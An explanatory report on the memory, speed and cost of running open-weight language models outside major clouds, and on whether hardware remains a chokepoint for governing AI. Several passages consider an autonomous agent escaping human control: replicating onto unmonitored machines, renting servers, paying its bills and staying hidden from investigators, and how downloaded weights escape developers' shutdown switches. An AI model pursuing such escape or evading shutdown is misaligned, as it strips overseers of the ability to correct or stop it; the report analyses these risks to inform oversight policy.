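# The hardware and cost of running capable AI models outside the major clouds

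## What it takes to run a model, and why the hardware might be a chokepoint

A large language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that multiplies them together. Once training has set the weights, any computer with enough memory to hold them can run the model. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models on machines they own or rent, and customers use these models over the internet. Alibaba, Google and, for a few of its models, OpenAI publish weights for anyone to download. Models released this way are called open-weight models. Someone who has downloaded one can run it without asking its developer, but they need hardware. The debate over whether capable AI can spread beyond the control of its developers and the large cloud companies is mostly about how much hardware it takes and who owns that hardware.

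A parameter is one of the numbers in the list, so a "27B" model has 27 billion of them. Models read and write text in tokens, units of about three-quarters of an English word. The computer works through the weights once to produce each new token, adds it to the text, and starts again. A 750-word reply therefore takes around a thousand passes through the weights.

Running one copy of a trained model takes far fewer chips than training it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a long policy paper on chips as a means of overseeing AI, describes training on supercomputers with tens of thousands of AI chips that draw up to dozens of megawatts. It estimates that running a single copy takes "perhaps only a few dozen chips". Most AI chips are still used to run models rather than train them, because companies run so many copies for so many people.

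### The chokepoint argument

Hardware matters to loss of control because somebody has to be able to stop a system that goes wrong. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report from the research institute RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) define loss of control as the failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. They warn that containment may fail if the system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. Computing hardware is the most basic of these resources. An agent (a model run in a loop with tools so that it can carry out multi-step tasks) can act only while some machine is running it. If capable models need rare machines, the owners of those machines can refuse to run an agent or shut it down, but nobody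 has that control if a common desktop computer is enough.

It is far from settled whether an agent could set itself up on new machines. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded the quality of 19 empirical studies and rated the evidence for autonomous replication "Speculative", because the two studies on it pointed in opposite directions. The evidence covers systems up to mid-2025, which the paper describes as a generation behind. The hardware requirements matter either way, because a person can also deliberately start an agent on a machine that no developer or cloud company oversees.

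The *compute chokepoint* is the idea that the hardware needed for capable AI is so scarce and concentrated that its owners can decide who runs the models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* bases this argument on four properties of chips. Large installations are easy to detect because they fill buildings and draw a great deal of power. Chips are excludable, meaning that users must own or rent them, and whoever physically holds them can cut a user off, for instance by unplugging the network cable. Officials can count chips, and a handful of firms dominate several key steps in making them. Model weights have almost none of these properties, so on this view chips are what governments can still control after the weights are released. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) likens weights to encryption software rather than to the centrifuges used to enrich uranium, and *The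 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the risks of a released model as spreading "internationally and irreversibly".

The argument has gaps, some of which its proponents acknowledged from the start. Finding a data centre does not reveal which models run inside it. To learn that, the owner has to monitor customers' workloads and distinguish the models from everything else on the machines, which raises privacy problems. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* also concedes that many individuals can download and run a released model themselves, so even very wide use need not involve much centrally owned hardware. The American export rules of 2022 and 2023 targeted data-centre chips and left gaming chips largely alone, and the same paper noted that more powerful consumer chips could undermine these rules. In *Beyond Training*,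 Ansari (2026) treats this as already happening. He includes compressing models to run on consumer hardware among the ways capability has shifted away from the training runs that regulators watch, displacing the chokepoint.

How much of a chokepoint the hardware remains depends on what it takes to run one copy of a given model. Two rules give a first estimate, one for memory and one for speed.

### How much memory a model needs

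The memory rule is a multiplication:

memory for weights (bytes) = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers usually release weights at 16 bits each, so a 27-billion-parameter model takes 27 × 16 ÷ 8 = 54 GB. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, which reduces quality somewhat. At 4 bits, the same model takes 13.5 GB.

Real file sizes are close to the rule's estimates. Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.6-27B*, reports that Alibaba's open-weight model of that name is 55.6 GB as released and 16.8 GB in a popular 4-bit version. The first figure is within 3 per cent of the rule's estimate. The second is about a quarter larger than the estimate for 4-bit weights, at nearly 5 bits per parameter, because such formats also store scaling factors and often keep the more sensitive weights at higher precision.

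The weights are not the whole bill. For every token already in the text, the computer also stores intermediate results so as not to compute them again, and this store is the KV cache (for "keys" and "values", the two kinds of result). Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, sets out its size:

KV cache per token (bytes) = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per number

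Layers are the successive stages of the network, and the number of KV heads and the head dimension together determine how many numbers each layer stores per token. Qwen-2.5-7B has 28 layers, 4 KV heads and a head dimension of 128, so at 2 bytes per number its KV cache takes 56 KB per token. Mistral-7B, a model of nearly the same size, needs 128 KB. At 8,192 tokens the two caches take 0.47 GB and 1.07 GB, which is small beside roughly 15 GB of weights. But unlike the weights, the cache grows with the length of the text. At 32,768 tokens Mistral's cache would reach 4.3 GB, more than the 3.6 GB its weights would take at 4 bits each. Agents tend to work over long texts, such as their own logs and whole files of code, so their caches tend to need more memory than a chatbot's.

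The software also needs working memory of its own, called overhead. In one of Chen's tests, the weights and cache came to 15.7 GB by calculation, but the program's memory use peaked at 23.2 GB. His setup was designed for measurement rather than to save memory, so the gap is probably larger than necessary. Still, a model may fail to load even if the calculation shows that it fits. Knoop and Holtmann (2026), in *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs*, tested open-weight models on gaming cards. They ran Google's Gemma 3 27B at 4 bits, but at 16 bits it did not fit in any of their configurations, the largest of which combined two 32 GB cards.

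### How fast it can write

Producing a token means reading the weights out of memory, and for a single user this reading usually takes longer than the arithmetic. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) puts the work at roughly one or two arithmetic operations per byte read, which leaves most of a modern chip's arithmetic units idle. (Reading a prompt is different, since the chip can process many tokens of it together, and there arithmetic is normally the limit.) So the number that matters is memory bandwidth, the bytes a second that a chip can read from its own memory:

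tokens per second for one user ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token

With a long text the KV cache joins the weights on the right-hand side, because the chip reads that too.

NVIDIA's RTX 5090 is a gaming card with 32 GB of memory. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Founders Edition* lists its bandwidth as 1.79 TB/s. The 16.8 GB version of Qwen3.6-27B fits in memory with 15 GB to spare, and dividing 1,790 GB/s by 16.8 GB gives a ceiling of about 107 tokens a second. The 16-bit version doesn't fit, so the speed rule doesn't apply to it.

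That is a ceiling, and real machines vary widely in how close they come to it. *LLMs or Naive Bayes?* (2026) did the same calculation for a small model on an older gaming card, the RTX 3090, and reached about 63 per cent of the ceiling. Chen measured three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four NVIDIA chips. With Qwen-2.5-7B and a short text, the L4, a modest data-centre card with 300 GB/s of bandwidth, reached 81 per cent of its ceiling. The H100, a far more expensive chip with 3,350 GB/s, reached 27 per cent.

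His explanation is that the main processor has to launch a long series of small operations for every token, and faster memory does not shorten the launch delay. He tested this by recording the series once and replaying it in one go. The H100 sped up by 26 per cent and the L4 by 3 per cent, as one would expect if launch delay were part of the problem, though the H100 still fell well short of its ceiling. The RTX 5090's bandwidth lies between those of two of his other chips, which reached 31 and 72 per cent on the same test, so roughly 35 to 75 tokens a second seems a fair guess for the 27B model on that card.

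Software matters about as much as the chip. In theory, going from 16 to 4 bits should make a model generate text nearly four times as fast. On the L4, Chen found that one common 4-bit method cut the time per token only from 62.3 to 59.4 milliseconds, while another cut it to 17.4. With the better method, the L4 took less than 1.5 times as long per token as an H100 running the 16-bit model (11.8 milliseconds), despite having an eleventh of the bandwidth. For a single agent, then, cheap hardware lags less than its specifications suggest, at least with small models.

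People read about 5 to 10 tokens a second, according to a rule of thumb in Engadget's *What hardware does your PC need to run a local AI model?*. Willison got 25.6 tokens a second from the 27B model on local hardware, which is comfortably fast enough for conversation. At that rate, an agent that has to write a million tokens to finish a job would need about eleven hours.

### Mixture of experts

The speed of many recent models depends less on their total size. A *mixture of experts* model divides much of its network into sub-networks, called experts, and routes each token through only a few of them. The parameters used for one token are the model's active parameters.

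OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has 21 billion parameters, uses 3.6 billion of them for each token, and takes up 14 GB as commonly distributed. Engadget cites a test in which it generated 205 tokens a second on an RTX 5090. A conventional ("dense") model of 14 GB could not exceed 128 on that card, because the card would have to read all 14 GB for each token. But gpt-oss-20b still needs the full 14 GB of memory, because the next token may require different experts (groups of parameters), and loading them from disk would be too slow.

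This trade-off is greater in larger models. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B has 397 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active, and Willison gives its size as 807 GB. At 16 bits, generating each token requires reading about 34 GB, compared with 55.6 GB for the dense 27B model. It could therefore generate text faster on memory of equal bandwidth, but it needs more than fourteen times the storage. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, uses the same design and has roughly 1.4 TB of weights. The design has made speed less of an obstacle to running large models, leaving memory capacity as the main one. A machine with a lot of ordinary, slower memory can run a large model of this kind at a tolerable speed, while a dense model of the same size would be very slow.

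### Why a busy server is cheaper per token

Everything so far concerns one user. A company that serves many can make one reading of the weights do for all of them: the chip loads a block of weights, applies it to every waiting request, and moves on. Engineers call this batching. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, written at the research organisation Epoch, gives the simplest case, with a dense model on one GPU (the kind of chip that does most AI work) and short texts:

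time per token = the larger of (bytes of weights ÷ bandwidth) and (2 × parameters × batch size ÷ arithmetic speed)

GPU-seconds per token = time per token ÷ batch size

As long as reading the weights from memory takes longer than the arithmetic, adding a request to the batch takes no extra time, so the cost per token is inversely proportional to the batch size. The saving ends when the two times are equal, at a batch size of (bytes per parameter × arithmetic speed) ÷ (2 × bandwidth). The number of parameters cancels out, so the best batch size depends on the chip and the precision, not on the size of the model. For an H100 at 16 bits, with about 990 trillion operations a second, it is roughly 300 requests. In this idealised case, each token costs some 300 times as much on a server with a single user as on a full one.

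The real gains from serving many requests at once are smaller but still large. By the memory rule, Qwen3-8B takes about 4 GB at 4 bits, which limits one user on an RTX 5090 to around 440 tokens a second. Knoop and Holtmann measured a total of 4,678 tokens a second on that card with 64 short requests at once. With prompts of about 2,000 tokens, going from 16 requests to 64 raised the total only from 889 to 1,683 tokens a second. Energy per token fell by about a third, and each user's speed halved. Longer prompts reduce the gain because each request needs its own KV cache, which other requests can't share. Doubling the length of the text from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens nearly halved throughput. Mixture-of-experts models also benefit less because different requests use different experts, so a host needs more simultaneous requests before most of the weights it reads are used by several of them.

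A large host can keep its batches full by pooling requests from thousands of customers. An agent with a server to itself pays more for the same work, unless it has enough parallel work to run many copies of itself. Small organisations have the same problem. Casoria, Araldo and colleagues (2026), in *From Hype to ROI*, modelled the use of language models in the centres where companies monitor their networks for attacks. They found that, at typical volumes of alerts, the GPUs for self-hosted models cost more than the models saved.

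Joining several GPUs gives more memory, but speed does not rise in proportion. After each layer, the chips exchange results, and nothing else can proceed until they finish. In Erdil's model, this wait grows with the number of chips, so past some point adding another GPU makes each token slower to generate. Data centres buy fast links so that they can use more GPUs before reaching that point. Gaming cards have slower links. When Knoop and Holtmann paired them, output on long prompts rose by between 14 and 57 per cent, and in one test two RTX 5090s produced less than a single card.

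### Where a model can run, and who holds the switch

Outside China, the general cloud companies Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the rental of computing power. Specialist clouds such as CoreWeave and Nebius mainly rent out GPUs. Rental marketplaces such as Vast.ai match customers with many separate machine owners. Knoop and Holtmann rented all their gaming cards through Vast.ai. A user can also buy a server, typically a node with eight data-centre GPUs, and keep it in an office or in rented rack space. Another option is a home computer with one or two gaming cards or a lot of ordinary memory.

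The options on this list differ in who could intervene. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) describes four things that a provider of computing power can do for a regulator: secure valuable models against theft, keep records, verify what customers are doing, and enforce rules by cutting them off. A large cloud company has staff for all of these. Someone who rents out a spare gaming card can cut a customer off but is unlikely to know what the customer was running. When the user owns the server or home computer, only an outside authority or a supplier of power or network access can intervene. Ansari found that 15 of the 20 mechanisms he examined for governing the running of models were already supported by commercial technology, but he based his ratings on large commercial providers and treats models on people's own hardware as a limit on what the ratings cover.

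An agent can also use a model without hosting it. Many companies run models on their own or rented hardware and sell the output by the token through an API, an interface that other programs can call. A buyer needs an account, some money and almost any computer. An agent could therefore run its loop and tools on a cheap machine while a company elsewhere runs the model. It would avoid the memory rule and get the low prices of a busy server, but it would depend on the seller, who can close the account. Only the developer or its partners sell access to a closed model, but any company can sell access to an open-weight model, so a customer refused by one seller can try another.

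OpenAI's gpt-oss models are available by both routes. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) recounts that OpenAI released them in August 2025 for download from Hugging Face, a site that distributes model files, and on the same day through Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft can suspend a customer who uses its cloud service, but a government that downloads the files can run them on a network with no outside connection, without dealing with OpenAI. This matters for proposals such as the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US Congress which, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office, would require frontier AI companies to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their advanced models in an emergency. A company can do that for copies on machines it controls, but not for copies that others have downloaded to their own servers.

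## The case that hardware is ceasing to limit who can run capable models

Some researchers think the limits of memory and speed are temporary. They treat a particular capability, such as writing a convincing fraudulent email or finding a flaw in a piece of software, as a fixed level that a model either reaches or doesn't. Reaching any such level takes less and less hardware, because developers learn to get the same performance out of smaller models. They conclude that an ordinary computer will eventually do whatever the strongest models can do now. This can happen even if the frontier (the most capable models in existence at a given date) always stays ahead, as long as the models that home computers can run keep improving too.

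Thompson writes in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that if small models have advanced capabilities as well as big ones, both developing countries and cybercriminals get better tools. If only big models have those capabilities, a few companies or countries dominate, and protecting their models from theft becomes crucial.

### Small models and rules based on compute

*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a RAND position paper, applies the argument to policy. It focuses on models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, which quantization increasingly allows people to run on cheap hardware. Puri claims that abilities once confined to frontier systems are moving into models of this size, and that rules built around large amounts of computing power do not cover these models.

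Part of his evidence comes from a public leaderboard on Hugging Face. He averaged the scores of over 5,000 open-weight models on six tests and tracked how large a model had to be to reach a given average. The size needed to score 35 per cent fell about tenfold in a year, halving every 3.6 months. The best model on the leaderboard scored 52 per cent, so this trend describes middling performance.

He also estimated the computing power needed for harmful campaigns. He broke documented cases of disinformation, phishing, voice cloning and deepfakes into the text, images and audio a model would have to generate, and measured the load on a V100, an older NVIDIA data-centre card. For every campaign, one V100 or one high-end Apple desktop chip could handle much of the estimated range. Ten V100s, which together cost thousands of dollars second-hand, would exceed even his upper estimates.

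Existing rules cover none of this. The EU AI Act sets its threshold for systemic risk at 10²⁵ training operations. Every model Puri considered falls below that threshold and runs on chips that American export controls don't restrict. Puri thinks lowering the limits would not help much, because limits low enough to stop the campaigns would also stop legitimate work. He profiled protein-structure prediction, call-centre transcription, spam detection and other common uses, and each needed more computing than any of the campaigns.

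Puri argues that even if limits on computing keep attacks small, a small attack can be enough. He puts a well-known campaign around the Brexit vote at only 50,000 to 100,000 posts.

Puri's simulation is good evidence that the material is cheap to produce, but much weaker evidence that a small model could run a campaign well, which he concedes nobody has fully proven. He says that if small models can't do it yet, they soon will, because capable models keep getting smaller. This part of the case therefore assumes the trend and can't also be evidence for it. He also accepts that developers may tune models to do well on benchmarks. The campaigns mostly involve generating many short pieces of content. It is harder for an agent to work unsupervised for days, and neither the leaderboard nor the simulation tests that.

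### How fast the training cost of a capability falls

Most research on the trend measures training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, rather than the model's size. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image classifier of 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019, halving every 16 months. The estimated decline for language models is faster but much less certain.

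Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single capability scale using results from 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

where k is how much a model gains from extra compute and b is the quality of the training method. They estimated k from twelve of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each Llama generation share a training recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among frontier models b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year. Each Llama generation gives a different k, though, and across them the yearly factor could be anywhere from 1 to 50.

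*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses a more direct method and gets a higher figure. For each of a series of capability levels, it finds the models that reached that level with the least compute to date and fits a line through them. Averaging the slopes with subjective weights implies that the compute needed falls 60-fold each year, while the median slope implies 16-fold. The researcher expected a fall of about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

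Each of these lines rests on a handful of models, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that the method sometimes produces absurd rates, such as 30,000-fold a year. Based on a review of the literature, its best guess is about 10-fold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. The fall is probably large, but the exact rate is too uncertain to base a forecast on.

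One reason to lean towards the higher estimates is that Ho and colleagues left out distilled models, which are small models trained on the outputs of a larger one. They did so because the larger model's training also contributed to the result, which makes sense for studying training methods. But a distilled model is just as easy to run no matter who paid to train the larger one, so it should count when estimating who can run a model with a given capability.

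### From cheaper training to a smaller model

Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens in the training text. A developer who needs less compute for a given capability can therefore use fewer parameters, less text, or both. If both shrink in the same proportion, the model's size falls by the square root of the saving. A sixfold saving each year then shrinks the model by a factor of about 2.4 each year, halving its size every 9.3 months.

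This is only a tendency, since developers can split the saving however they like. DistilBERT, an early distilled model that Epoch AI uses as an example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 per cent of the training compute, but it was only 40 per cent smaller. Developers who expect heavy use, however, have a reason to train a small model on extra text, because small models cost less to run.

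*Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) defines a model's capability density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its performance, divided by the number it actually has. Among open-weight models released since 2023, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months, so after that time a model half the size could match the same performance. This is close to the rate Puri found on his leaderboard.

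*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three of the slower estimates, in which the compute needed for a fixed level of capability halves every 6 to 8 months. One comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which uses the prices of open-weight models to estimate how fast the compute needed to run a model, rather than train it, has fallen.

The effect of these rates is easiest to see with a large model. Going from Kimi K3's weights, about 1,561 GB (1.4 TB in the binary units that some software uses), to the 32 GB of an RTX 5090 takes this many halvings:

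log₂(1,561 ÷ 32) ≈ 5.6

The date then depends on how long each halving takes.

| Basis for the halving time | Size halves every | Time for 5.6 halvings | Date, counting from October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct measurement in *Densing Law of LLMs* | 3.3 months | 18 months | Spring 2028 |
| Sixfold yearly fall in training compute from Ho and colleagues, split evenly between size and text | 9.3 months | 52 months | Early 2031 |
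| Training compute halving every 8 months, the slowest figure in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, split evenly | 16 months | 90 months | Spring 2034 |

So estimates that all describe fast progress give dates for the same event that are six years apart. Other corrections have less effect. Keeping 8 GB of the card free for the KV cache and overhead adds 0.4 to the number of halvings needed, while a card with twice the memory would reduce it by one. Quantization can supply some of the halvings, but only once, and it offers little for a model that its developer already releases at 4 bits.

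*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a Hugging Face community article, compares the best open-weight models that would run on the same machine, a MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory, two years apart. The best model scored 10 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of many benchmarks, in May 2024 and 47 two years later. The newer model fitted only with many of its weights compressed to about 2 bits each, so some of the improvement came from heavier compression.

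These trends all come from benchmarks, and the model size required falls faster for some abilities than for others. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested factual recall in 100 open-weight models and found that models ten times larger scored about 15 percentage points higher. If factual recall followed the densing law, models of a fixed size would also have gained about 15 points a year. They gained less than 2, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A small new model may therefore reason as well as a large old one but recall far fewer facts. An agent with internet access can make up some of the difference by looking facts up, but someone would have to store reference material with an offline agent.

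Improvements in training may also help small models less than large ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical method that halves the compute needed for a tiny training run but cuts it a thousandfold for a very large one. Epoch AI thinks such methods account for an important part of the measured progress, though its supporting experiments used very small models. If Epoch AI is right, rates of progress measured on frontier training runs overstate how fast models that fit on a gaming card will improve.

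### Two dated forecasts

In the conference talk *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) predicted that a single RTX 5090 graphics card would run "GLM 5.2 class intelligence" within roughly 18 months, or by late 2027. GLM 5.2 is a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Osman expects a future model of similar ability to fit on the card, not GLM 5.2 itself. Osman, whose company Osmantic helps people run models on their own hardware, called the forecast conservative.

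GLM 5.2 has 744 billion parameters by its developer's count, and SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* lists 753 billion in the released files. A 32 GB card could hold at most 64 billion parameters at 4 bits, with no room for anything else. Reducing the parameter count to 64 billion in 18 months would take 3.5 halvings, or one every five months. Reducing it to 27 billion, which would leave memory free, would take 4.8 halvings, or one every 3.8 months. Osman's forecast relies on the densing law and needs progress at close to the law's rate. At 9.3 months per halving, the same reductions would take between 33 and 45 months.

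His best example is Qwen3.6-27B, which he says beats Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a model released only a few months earlier with nearly 15 times as many parameters. Notes published with the talk support this for some coding tests, but the larger model still does better on several tests of knowledge and reasoning. The comparison also overstates the trend because the larger model is a mixture of experts and the smaller one is dense. Some of the reduction in stored size comes from this change of design, which a developer can make only once.

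A second forecast starts from a closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029*, Pateder expects an ordinary laptop with about 16 GB of memory to run a model of equal ability by around the start of 2029. He assumes that open-weight models trail the frontier by about four months on benchmarks and that models small enough for a laptop keep improving. The forecast is cautious in one respect, because he leaves out any improvement in laptops. But it covers only benchmark scores, and he expects equal performance on real work to take another 6 to 12 months, which would move the date to between mid-2029 and early 2030. Anthropic has not published Fable 5's size, so readers can't check this forecast by counting halvings, as they can with Osman's.

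### Whether a fixed level is what matters

If the middle row of the table is about right, a desktop computer in 2031 will be able to do what Kimi K3 does now. How much this matters depends on whether today's level of ability will still be enough to cause harm in 2031, and I think the argument is most open to challenge on this point.

For some tasks, a model that lags the best ones will clearly be good enough. Pateder points out that a smarter model won't plan a better dinner, and that many kinds of work have a point beyond which extra intelligence adds little. Harmful tasks can have such a point too. Puri cites an experiment in which models with as few as 7 billion parameters were as politically persuasive as many larger ones. Epoch AI raises the gravest example, a model good enough to help a novice develop a biological weapon. The existence of a better model elsewhere doesn't make that one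 less dangerous. Defenders could use the better model to design a vaccine, but Puri doubts that they could produce and distribute it as easily as an attacker could release a pathogen.

Other harms depend on how attackers' capabilities compare with defenders'. Spam and spam filters have improved together for decades, and a model that gets past the filters of 2026 may fail against those of 2031. By then, defenders with stronger models may also have found and fixed the software flaws that a 2026-level model could exploit, at least in maintained systems.

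An agent outside human control would probably need about the same ability from one year to the next to rent a server and pay the bill, but if investigators with the newest models were looking for it, staying hidden would take more ability each year.

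## The case that the strongest models stay tied to data centres

People who expect hardware to keep limiting AI see most serious dangers as contests, like the one between a hidden agent and its investigators. They accept that any fixed capability gets cheaper, but they expect each year's strongest models to need hardware that few people own, and they think new dangers will mostly appear in those models first. If they are right, overseeing large data centres catches the worst risks early, even while older capabilities spread to home computers.

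### Running a model is harder to oversee than training one

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* gives the standard argument for this view, which is that chips can be detected and counted, people can be denied access to them, and few firms make them. The paper applies these properties mainly to training. How well they hold for running a model depends on how many copies someone runs.

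Serving a popular frontier model takes thousands of chips in specialised data centres. The paper cites an estimate that only about 140 data centres of the largest class, above roughly 100 megawatts, existed in 2023, few enough for governments to watch. But a single copy of a model needs so little hardware that finding the computer it runs on is extremely difficult, which is one of the paper's main arguments for rules on training as well as on use. Counting an organisation's chips shows the most copies it could run at once, but doesn't help anyone find a single copy.

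Denying people access to chips can stop them from running AI models as effectively as from training them, provided they don't own the chips. Chipmaking is concentrated for both uses. In 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90 per cent of the contract market for the most advanced chips. But this concentration gives control only until the chips are sold. According to the paper, phones and other personal devices will probably run a great deal of AI, and no single party is likely to be able to control most of them, but they will probably be unsuitable for the most powerful models, which need many chips joined by fast links. So denying access will keep people from running the strongest models only if those models stay too large for hardware that individuals own.

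Existing law makes little use of even the properties that carry over. Ansari compared the EU AI Act's threshold, the since-revoked American executive order, and Britain's emerging rules. All three attach duties to the computing used to train models, not to the computing used to run them.

### How capabilities can spread while the leaders stay ahead

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls the falling amount of computing needed for a given capability the most widely discussed structural threat to this kind of oversight. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why it need not remove the leaders' advantage. They write

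performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

where f_h converts money into computing operations and f_a converts operations into performance. Better chips improve f_h and better training methods improve f_a.

Every such improvement has an *access effect*, which means that a given performance costs less, so more people can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. It also has a *performance effect*, which means that a given budget buys higher performance. This helps those with the largest budgets too, so they can stay ahead.

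The formula describes training, and Pilz and colleagues accept that people who download released weights don't have to pay to train the model. But both effects apply equally to the memory needed to run a model, as long as larger models do better than smaller ones trained at the same time.

Suppose that doubling a model's memory always adds 5 points to its score on some test, and that better training adds 10 points a year at every size. A home computer has 32 GB for the model. A data-centre cluster has 2,048 GB, which is six doublings more, so its model stays 30 points ahead.

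| | Now | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home computer, 32 GB | 50 | 80 | 100 |
| Cluster that stays at 2,048 GB | 80 | 110 | 130 |
| Cluster that doubles its memory every year | 80 | 125 | 155 |

After three years the home computer scores 80, which is the cluster's score today. The memory needed for that score has fallen from 2,048 GB to 32 GB, which is the access effect. Meanwhile the cluster has risen to 110 on the same hardware, which is the performance effect, so the gap is still 30 points. If the cluster's owner also doubles its memory every year, the gap grows to 45 points after three years and 55 after five.

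This example fits both views. If a model that scores 80 is dangerous in itself, home computers will be able to run a dangerous model in three years, however far ahead the cluster is. But if a model is dangerous because it outperforms the one on the cluster, home computers get no closer to running a dangerous one.

The lead eventually disappears if the score has a ceiling. Classifiers, for instance, have read over 99 per cent of handwritten digits correctly since the early 2000s, so more computing adds almost nothing. With a ceiling of 100 in the example, the cluster would reach it in two years and the home computer would catch up in five. Pilz and colleagues discuss such ceilings at length, but their model is conceptual and their curves are not estimates of real rates. The model explains how a lead could last, but other evidence is needed to show whether it does.

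Google's small Gemma models have improved but fallen further behind the best models on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Gemma 2 27B scored 122.4 in June 2024, and the slightly larger Gemma 4 31B scored 142.4 in April 2026. Over the same period, the best score of any model rose from 130.0 to 158.6, so the gap grew from 7.6 to 16.2 points. The result depends somewhat on the choice of small model. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, which came out twelve days after Gemma 4, scored 145.0, which would make the gap about 13.5 points. The scores are also uncertain by several points.

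### Why the leaders' advantage might grow

Pilz and colleagues hold every budget constant in their basic model, but real budgets have grown. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, the computing used to train notable models doubled about every six months from 2010, while the computing a dollar could buy doubled only every two to two and a half years. Higher spending made up much of the difference. Pilz and colleagues put the cost of training GPT-3 in 2020 at about $4.6 million and cite a report of up to $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023. They think this growth can't continue indefinitely, but expect it to extend the leaders' advantage in the near term. Large developers can also keep their best methods secret. OpenAI published the design of GPT-2 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4.

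A developer that releases a model's weights shares the benefits of its spending and its methods. But anyone who downloads the weights still has to run the model, and the strongest open-weight models have grown. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, from July 2024, takes 810 GB at 16 bits and scores 129.0 on the Epoch index. Kimi K3, from July 2026, takes nearly twice as much storage and scores 157.3, about 12 points above Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, which was released three months earlier. The frontier has been rising by about 14 points a year, so the gap in release dates explains less than half of that 12-point difference.

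This is fairly good evidence that developers use better training methods to improve large models as well as to shrink them. It doesn't show that the largest models will always be the best, and one pair of releases two years apart isn't enough to establish how fast the largest models are growing.

### Abilities that need hardware at every use

Since late 2024, developers have got much better results by letting models work longer on each answer. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of working before it replies. A system can also run many copies of a model on the same problem and pick the best result. Both are forms of *inference scaling* (inference means running a trained model). Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* credits it with most of the recent progress. Epoch AI's figures fit this claim. The best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since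 September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. But reasoning models also receive extra training, so longer working may not explain the whole difference.

A developer pays for training once, whereas inference scaling adds to the cost of every use. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), Ord considers what would happen if developers used a hundred times more computing per task instead of training larger models. The same chips could then run only a hundredth as many copies. Anyone who stole the weights or downloaded them for free would still need the hardware to run them, so the weights alone would be worth less. Ord concludes that open-weight models would become somewhat less important.

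Long reasoning is a serious burden for a home computer. At the 25.6 tokens a second that Willison got from a 27B model, a 1,000-token answer takes 39 seconds. Generating a hundred times as many tokens takes 65 minutes, and ten thousand times as many takes four and a half days. Ord reports that OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much computing as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model, so the last figure is more realistic than it may look. Longer reasoning also needs a larger KV cache, which at Mistral-7B's rate would fill about 13 GB for 100,000 tokens. A single card is better suited to many short attempts in parallel than to one long one, because it can batch them, but a cluster can run far more of them.

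Inference scaling also helps people with little hardware, if they can wait. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, argue that it shrinks the gap between frontier models and the rest. In one of their examples, recursive self-aggregation, in which a model repeatedly combines its own attempts, brought the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B level with larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. These are results on selected tests, and Goemans and colleagues say that extra inference can make up for a weaker model only within limits. Ord adds that the gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude.

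Ord also accepts that inference scaling could make some misuse easier. Someone who wants a few answers about a biological weapon can afford a great deal of computing for each. An agent operating on its own would need thousands of answers to earn money, maintain its servers and respond to events. It would need many of them quickly, and it would pay for the extra computing every time. Inference scaling therefore seems a bigger obstacle for a self-sustaining agent than for a patient person with one dangerous question.

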